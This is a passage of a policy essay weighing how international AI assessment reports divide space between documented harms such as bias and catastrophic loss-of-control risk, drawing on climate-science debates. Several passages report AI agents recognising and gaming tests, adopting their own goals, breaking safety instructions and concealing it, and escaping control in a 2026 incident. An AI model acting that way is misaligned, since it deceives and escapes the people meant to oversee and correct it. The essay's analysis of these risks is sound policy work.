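The claim that some people are left out fits the 2024 interim report fairly well. In his closing note, Bengio says the team took input from only "a very limited set of civil society organisations", and he invites others to send evidence for the next edition. Critics of AI companies did take part, but as experts. Deborah Raji, known for her research on bias in face recognition, belonged to the writing group, and Nelson was a senior adviser. A warehouse worker whose shifts depend on an algorithm, or an applicant whom a hiring system rejected, had no obvious way to contribute.

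Community groups are also absent from much other work on AI safety, as the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society notes in its account of a November 2023 workshop at Stanford. The Center adds that their exact role remains an open question. Lazar helped to organise the workshop, which brought safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024).

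Civil-society groups may be most useful to an assessment report when they identify harms that nobody has studied. A trade union might know that an employer's software is dismissing people months before any researcher publishes on it. The panel would still have to check the account and grade the evidence. Civil-society reviewers read the 2026 draft, which is an improvement, but the team had already chosen the subjects by then. People who want a section on discrimination need to take part when the panel decides the scope.

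### What Ireland's panel member put on record

In 2024, the Safety Report's advisory panel had 32 members, nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. Members could record any remaining disagreements at the end of the interim report. Only Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe of the research funder Science Foundation Ireland, did so, and he recorded two views.

His first concern was that the report's tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that it describes the future of AI as open, but thought its language could make the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did, so policymakers might take less notice of the report.

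He also wanted future editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democratic processes and the spread of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He wanted them to explain the role of human rights assessments before developers build and release AI systems, and called the lack of this "a significant omission".

Seoighe's notes support a narrower complaint than the displacement objection: that the first edition paid too little attention to rights. He didn't say that catastrophic risks had taken the place of the missing material. A report can be too negative about bias and fraud as well as about loss of control. The material he found missing is also mainly a remedy, so adding it would lengthen the chapter on managing risks.

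The silence of the other 31 members is weak evidence of whether they agreed with him. They had only a few months to contribute, and some may have raised similar points earlier and been satisfied with the changes.

Bengio attributed the gaps to a lack of time, which he said left many important issues "unaddressed or only covered briefly". He named the environment and the global divide in AI as subjects for fuller treatment next time, and the 2025 edition covered both more fully.

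Critics of the two 2026 reports could make a stronger case. The Safety Report team removed the section on bias when it narrowed the report's scope. The UN Panel discussed loss of control in its executive summary but didn't mention discrimination there. But some criticism of the UN report concerns other matters, such as the Panel's ties to donors.

### Concern for both, and safeguards for both

The most common reply is that people can worry about two things at once. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, called it absurd to assume otherwise. They also thought *Nature*'s editors had been reckless, because an influential journal should have very strong grounds before it dismisses a possible extinction. Hospitals apply the same reasoning when they give heart tests to many healthy people with mild chest pain, since sending one person home with a heart attack would be much worse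 than running unnecessary tests.

Price and Connelly have a good argument against ignoring catastrophic risks, but a panel can't use it to decide how much to write about them. A report has limited space, just as a hospital has limited beds. Richards and colleagues would add that some dangers are remote enough to get only modest funding, as asteroid strikes do, even though the worst case would be terrible.

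A better reply is that some safeguards work against both kinds of harm. The "Stochastic Parrots" researchers supported the watermarking proposal in a letter they otherwise condemned. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argue that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. The organisations that wrote to Sunak said that doing so would lay the foundations for managing future risks. Requiring companies to report incidents could reveal both a biased hiring system and an agent that has broken out of its test environment.

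A panel can save space by explaining each shared safeguard once and listing the risks it applies to. But some safeguards address only one kind of risk. An audit of a lender's decisions won't show whether an AI agent can copy itself, and filters that block questions about pathogens don't help people a lender has unfairly refused. Even when two risks share a safeguard, the panel needs separate pages for the evidence on each.

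### Ordinary harms that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) questions the division between ordinary harms and catastrophes. She calls the usual picture of catastrophe decisive risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. She adds accumulative risk, in which many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

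She uses systems analysis, the study of how parts of a complex system affect each other, to describe how this could happen. A small failure spreads through connected systems and grows as other failures build on it. Past some threshold, a minor shock is enough to bring down the whole system. A single failed power station can cause a wide blackout in much the same way.

Her main illustration is an imagined world in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new ones have appeared. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. For example, a government that people don't trust will struggle to manage mass unemployment.

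If Kasirzadeh is right, pages on disinformation and lost jobs are partly about catastrophe too, so the two sides are competing for space less than they think. Loi and colleagues suggest a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy and leave the world unable to cooperate against existential threats. They complain that longtermists neglect such chains because they are hard to model.

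However, the argument makes the ethics side rely on conjecture, because researchers have documented several of the individual harms but not their combination into a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh presents her scenario as a thought experiment and leaves open how anyone would identify the threshold. Ranked by strength of evidence, the collapse would fall in the lowest category, alongside permanent loss of control. She also says that not every social harm has existential implications, so the argument can't justify giving space to all of them.

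A report should cover discrimination whether or not it contributes to a catastrophe, since someone who loses a job because of a biased system has suffered a harm that a government may need to prevent. A panel could use Kasirzadeh's idea in a short section on how risks interact, with its own label for the strength of the evidence. It could then justify the section on discrimination by the harm to the people affected.

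### Why a page limit makes displacement real

Concern about extinction and concern about bias can rise together because public attention to AI can grow. When more people worry about the technology, newspapers can run more stories and governments can hire more staff. A chapter with a fixed number of pages, however, can give more space to one section only by cutting another.

The risk chapter of the Safety Report grew in the 2025 edition, and its sections on loss of control and bias both got longer, so neither grew at the other's expense. In the 2026 edition, the chapter shrank and no longer had a section on bias.

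The sections on loss of control and biological weapons also got shorter, so they didn't take the pages that bias lost. A critic could blame the new section on human autonomy with about as much justification as the section on loss of control.

When a page limit forces cuts, the team decides which sections to shorten. To keep five pages on bias in 2026 without exceeding the chapter's 51 pages, the team would have had to cut five pages elsewhere. Shortening every other section in proportion would have reduced the section on loss of control from eight pages to a little over seven, while taking all five pages from that section would have left it with three.

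Nobody outside the team knows whether it had a page limit, and it could perhaps have published 56 pages instead. The extra section would still have taken writers and reviewers time and given officials more to read. Space is even tighter in an executive summary, where adding a sentence about AI agents can easily mean cutting one about discrimination.

The objection is therefore strongest when it is about what an additional page should cover. An official who has read eight pages on loss of control will usually learn less from a ninth than from a first page on bias. Someone can accept this without believing that the public is distracted, that companies are scheming or that extinction is unlikely. The Safety Report team could answer that the UN Panel covers bias, but that helps only officials who read both reports.

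## The objection that catastrophic risks are understated

Someone on the safety side could reply that an official may read all eight pages on loss of control and still think of it as one AI problem among several. On this view, chapters of similar length make possible extinction seem only as serious as unreliable chatbots, and readers find "experts disagree" reassuring. They could also argue that a panel leaves out its gravest findings when it needs consensus, and that if it waits for proof of an irreversible disaster, the proof will come too late to use.

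Three search queries found no safety organisation or researcher making this complaint in print about the Safety Report or the UN report, but that is too small a search to show that the complaint is rare. If it is rare, one reason may be that Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, is among the best-known people on the safety side. The closest published arguments are about public debate, government policy and climate science, and some apply to the two reports better than others.

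### One item among many

Bengio makes the fullest argument in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay he wrote soon after the 2024 interim Safety Report. He argues that experts can disagree about how likely extinction is and still agree that it needs special attention, "if only to make sure that their probability is infinitesimal". He adds that severe threats to democracy and human rights also deserve much more attention than they get.

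The complaint that the 2026 Safety Report treats all risks alike fits its executive summary better than its risk chapter, where loss of control has the longest section. In the summary, Bengio and colleagues give each risk one paragraph of 33 to 76 words. Loss of control gets the most, at 76, but jobs get 70 and human autonomy gets 65.

The 76 words also leave out what would happen to people. They only define loss of control, explain that current systems aren't capable of it, and describe models that can recognise a test. Even the paragraph on human autonomy names a consequence, loneliness. Near its start, the summary does say that the more uncertain risks "could be severe", but an official could take that to mean anything from a recession to extinction. The summary understates loss of control mainly by omitting its consequences, and a longer section in the body wouldn't fix that.

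### What readers take from "experts disagree"

Because the stakes are so high, Bengio wants very strong evidence before anyone concludes there is nothing to worry about. He says many of the reassuring arguments he hears are intuitions without a convincing chain of reasoning. If he is right about the burden of proof, disagreement among experts is a reason for concern. A city would close a bridge if half its engineers thought it might collapse, even if the other half disagreed. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can inspect a bridge, while the experts are arguing about AI systems that nobody has built.

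Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. An official who reads only that experts disagree will probably place that burden where they were already inclined to. A panel that doesn't recommend policies can't make that choice for the official, but it can describe what would follow if each group of experts were right.

The complaint fits the 2024 highlights best, because they describe four risks as "debated among researchers". The 2026 summary has no such phrase about loss of control. The part most likely to reassure readers is its statement that current systems lack the necessary capabilities. In his essay, Bengio objects to people who talk as though AI will stay at its current level. The 2026 summary avoids this mistake by adding in the same sentence that systems are improving in relevant areas, but a hurried reader may remember only the first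 half. Nobody seems to have tested how officials interpret either wording.

### What consensus leaves out

Ressa told reporters in July 2026 that the UN Panel had deliberately been cautious and had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). She also described the report as the floor of the Panel's concern. Both remarks support the objection. A danger that only fifteen of the forty members considered grave would presumably have been left out or softened.

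The Safety Report is less exposed to this problem, because its writers have full discretion and don't need agreement from the government-nominated experts. Neither panel has published the findings it dropped, so outsiders can't tell whether most of them concerned catastrophes. Members could also disagree about documented harms, such as how much chatbots contributed to particular deaths.

An assessment can leave out an alarming claim without understating the risk. Deccan Chronicle's *Facts Over Fear* (2026) mentions a research engineer who left Google DeepMind in July and said it might already be "too late to avoid" humanity's eradication by AI. A panel shouldn't adopt that view just because one engineer holds it. But if a substantial minority of experts shared it, the panel should say so and give their reasons, even if most of its members disagreed.

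### Evidence that arrives too late

Bengio argues that governments need years, perhaps decades, to set up laws, regulators and treaties. Nobody knows when AI will match human experts at almost any mental task, and he says most AI researchers, himself included, expected ChatGPT's abilities to be decades away. A government that waits for proof before it starts work may therefore run out of time.

Both panels accept this as part of the evidence dilemma, so a critic would have to show that they forget it when they decide what to write about each risk. The UN Panel discusses loss of control at length in its executive summary, which suggests that it did not forget.

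This complaint may apply better to policymakers than to the panels. Policymakers moved away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) called this "all to the good", arguing that resources are limited and other AI harms are more urgent. The commentary accepts that governments will eventually need protection against existential risk, but says there is "plenty of time" to develop it. Two of its reasons are that language models no longer showed signs of exponential improvement and that AI systems do nothing unless people tell them to.

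Later evidence has weakened both reasons. A year later, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cited evidence that the complexity of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a figure also reported in The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. In September 2026, the panel warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Someone who accepts the Brookings argument but now expects faster progress should want existential risk to get more attention.

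### The same dispute about climate change

Climate researchers have argued about whether their field neglects catastrophes. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) called worldwide collapse or human extinction from climate change a "dangerously underexplored topic", without claiming that either was likely. They were concerned about the range of possible outcomes. The IPCC's best estimate is that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 3 °C, but Kemp and colleagues cite an 18% chance that the figure is above 4.5 °C.

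Kemp and colleagues suggest several reasons for the neglect. The Paris Agreement made 1.5 °C and 2 °C the natural levels to study, and it is hard to work out how one crisis might set off another. Scientists also try not to sound alarmist, and the IPCC's consensus process can reinforce this caution. Part of the evidence Kemp and colleagues cite comes from two studies by Jehn and colleagues, which counted mentions of temperatures in IPCC reports. Kemp co-wrote both studies, so they aren't independent support.

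They want researchers to study the worst cases partly because some decision rules require knowing them. The minimax rule, for example, ranks policies by their worst outcomes. Studying a catastrophe can also prompt people to try to prevent it, as in 1983, when the idea of "nuclear winter" strengthened support for disarmament.

Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agreed that researchers should study catastrophic outcomes but denied that researchers were neglecting them. By their count, two very similar high-emission scenarios, now widely considered implausible, made up about half of all scenario mentions in the impact volumes of the IPCC's last two assessments. A more plausible high-emission scenario leads to 2.1–3.5 °C of warming by 2100. The projected economic damage is roughly 2% to 15% of global output that year,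 and most countries would still be much richer than today.

They also warned that exaggeration can do harm. Fears of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021, Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. Burgess and colleagues feared that more work on implausible catastrophes would crowd out work on more likely futures, much as the ethics side fears that attention to catastrophes will crowd out work on documented harms.

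*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that scenario mentions are a poor measure of attention to catastrophe. A researcher can use the highest-emissions scenario in every chart without asking whether failed harvests might lead to war. Moderate warming could also end in catastrophe if societies are fragile or respond badly. The reply lists five layers of risk: emissions, the Earth's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies and how people react. If each layer independently had a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe would be about 5%. The 99% is only an illustration, and with 99.9% the result falls to about 0.5%.

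The two groups disagree more about what counts as studying catastrophes than about whether to study them. The same question arises with AI. A page about models that recognise when they are being tested counts towards the total for loss of control, but it may not cover what would happen if nobody could stop such a model. The eight pages in the 2026 Safety Report could therefore cover the warning signs at length with little about the catastrophe itself.

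### Scientists who err on the side of less alarm

In *Climate change prediction*, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) examined sceptics' claim that climate scientists had exaggerated. They reviewed studies that compared earlier IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001, the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by an average of less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. IPCC projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

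Other comparisons were less one-sided. The IPCC's first assessment projected more warming than occurred, and the next three were roughly accurate. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a small set of projections to examine, and some of the studies used overlapping data.

Brysse and colleagues call the pattern "erring on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint, so they demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Other researchers had already found that consensus tends to hide extreme possibilities. Brysse and colleagues add that consensus is biased against dramatic ones in particular, and they suspect the tendency is stronger in groups writing assessments than in individual scientists.

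Scientists can face harsh criticism when they warn of a harm that doesn't occur. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that a large hole in the ozone layer could open over the Arctic that spring. They had found the chlorine compound that makes such a hole possible, but the late winter was unexpectedly warm and no hole formed. A *Washington Times* editorial called the warning "the cry of the apocalyptic", and a NASA spokesman said the agency wouldn't issue another press release until it had "a complete story to tell". An Arctic ozone hole comparable to some Antarctic ones did form in the winter of 2010–11.

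Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the Antarctic ozone hole, told the researchers that climate scientists' own best guesses were often more pessimistic than those in IPCC reports. If the same is true of AI panels, their members privately expect worse outcomes than the reports describe. Ressa's remark about the floor of the Panel's concern is consistent with this.

But climate scientists in the 1990s faced attacks mainly for sounding too worried, whereas AI researchers can expect criticism for sounding either too worried or not worried enough. Some AI researchers also gain attention by warning of extinction, and AI companies may benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful. AI reports could therefore be biased towards either overstating or understating catastrophic risks.

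A panel could find out by checking its old statements against later events, as the climate researchers did. The capability forecasts in the 2026 Safety Report are a good place to start, since people can score them. The attack on Hugging Face is already one awkward case, since it came five months after Bengio and colleagues said that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. The statement may still have been correct, and one case can't show a pattern.

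### Where the climate comparison fails

Bengio accepts that nobody has a model for AI comparable to climate models, which rest on physics that scientists have tested for more than a century. The only numbers available are people's subjective estimates, which he compares to economists' long-term predictions. He thinks policy shouldn't be based on these estimates alone, but that they are still "an important signal".

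The comparison holds better for the later layers in Kemp and colleagues' list. They describe climate damage as a matter of "deep uncertainty", in which nobody knows the probabilities, and no tested theory predicts how a society will cope with failed harvests. They still think researchers should study such outcomes. Their reasoning also supports describing how an AI catastrophe could happen, but it doesn't establish how many pages an assessment should give to that description.

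### How much severity can justify

Critics can reply that if severity alone justified including a risk, a panel would have no limit on what to include, since a large enough loss can outweigh even a tiny probability. Bengio considers this objection as a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the loss from being wrong would be infinite. He answers that AI risk doesn't depend on tiny probabilities or infinite losses. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction-level harm at 5%. But his answer relies on the kind of estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor consider too unreliable to use.

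*The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) suggests a different limit. Regulators make insurers hold capital against the risk of their own ruin. A society could likewise decide how large a risk of the very worst climate outcome it will accept, and set policy to stay below that level. This would provide a stopping point, but insurers can estimate their risk from records of past claims, and no similar records exist for loss of control. Governments, not scientists, would have to choose the acceptable level. A panel could help by describing what evidence would show that the risk was below it.

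The amount of explanation a catastrophic risk needs is a more practical limit on its space in a report. The writers can stop once they have described the worst outcome, the steps that could lead to it and where experts disagree, since writing more would not make extinction any more serious.

Alarming reports can also lose readers, as Ireland's panel member feared in 2024. The ozone case shows that a warning that doesn't come true can damage the scientists who issued it, even when they had good grounds. It also shows that scientists can overreact by staying silent. A panel could reduce both dangers by naming the conditions a warning depends on, such as the cold weather that an Arctic ozone hole requires. For loss of control, the conditions would include continued AI progress and the failure of particular safeguards.

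The risk of losing readers doesn't require a panel to hide the stakes, and stating them takes little space. Bengio and colleagues could have written this paragraph for the 2026 summary:

Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Some experts consider this implausible and others likely. In the worst case, loss of control could kill everyone. Current systems lack the capabilities this would require, but they are improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. Models increasingly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

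The revised version has 70 words, six fewer than the original. An official would learn how bad the outcome could be and that experts disagree about how likely it is, without the panel adding a line to the summary.

### What the 2026 incidents change

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports the safety side, because it happened outside a laboratory. In its September brief, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that agents may knowingly violate safety instructions and conceal it. The panel also questions whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand and plan around them. People who dismissed the whole argument about loss of control as fiction now have reason to give it more weight.

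The incident also weakens the claim that evidence comes too late, since it gave governments a warning while people could still stop the agents. But governments can't count on getting another such warning. The Panel expects agents to become harder to monitor and better at hiding their activity, so a later failure might go unnoticed until it was much more serious.

The incident doesn't show that loss of control needs more pages than it had. The Panel's default explanation is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is a reason to describe the failed precautions rather than predict a catastrophe. The brief separates what happened in 2026 from possible futures, then examines how the same mechanisms could cause greater harm in more capable agents. It also reviews methods from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and layers of safeguards. Panel member Qinghua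 Lu says these may not be enough for more capable agents.

A chapter on loss of control could follow the same plan. It would describe the agents' goal, the safeguards that failed and how people regained control, then identify which further abilities an agent would need to stop them. Most of this could replace older laboratory examples, so the incidents are a better reason to make the chapter more specific than to make it longer.

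### How both objections can be right

The ethics side and the safety side seem to want opposite changes, but both can have a fair complaint about the same report.

| Report | Evidence for the ethics side | Evidence for the safety side |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 Safety Report | No section on bias, and eight pages on loss of control | The summary doesn't describe what loss of control would do to people |
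| UN preliminary report | The executive summary doesn't name discrimination | The Panel included only findings with broad consensus |

The ethics side's evidence is mostly about how much space reports give each risk, while the safety side's is mostly about how they word the risks. A report could therefore give less space to loss of control and still state the danger more clearly, for example if an editor gave a page of that section to bias and added a plain sentence about extinction to the summary.

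The safety side's objection is weaker for the UN report, because the Panel already warns of "catastrophic outcomes" in the executive summary. People who saw only The Straits Times headline would be unlikely to think the Panel had played down the danger.

In his essay, Bengio says people have asked him to stop talking about catastrophic risks because the subject takes attention from existing harms to human rights. He replies that nobody asks climate campaigners to be quiet for the sake of children in forced labour, and that people focused on AI safety and people focused on AI ethics both want governments to regulate AI. But when a report has a fixed page limit, the two sides still conflict if the safety side wants the longest section made longer, or if the ethics side wants the worst outcome left out because it might distract readers.
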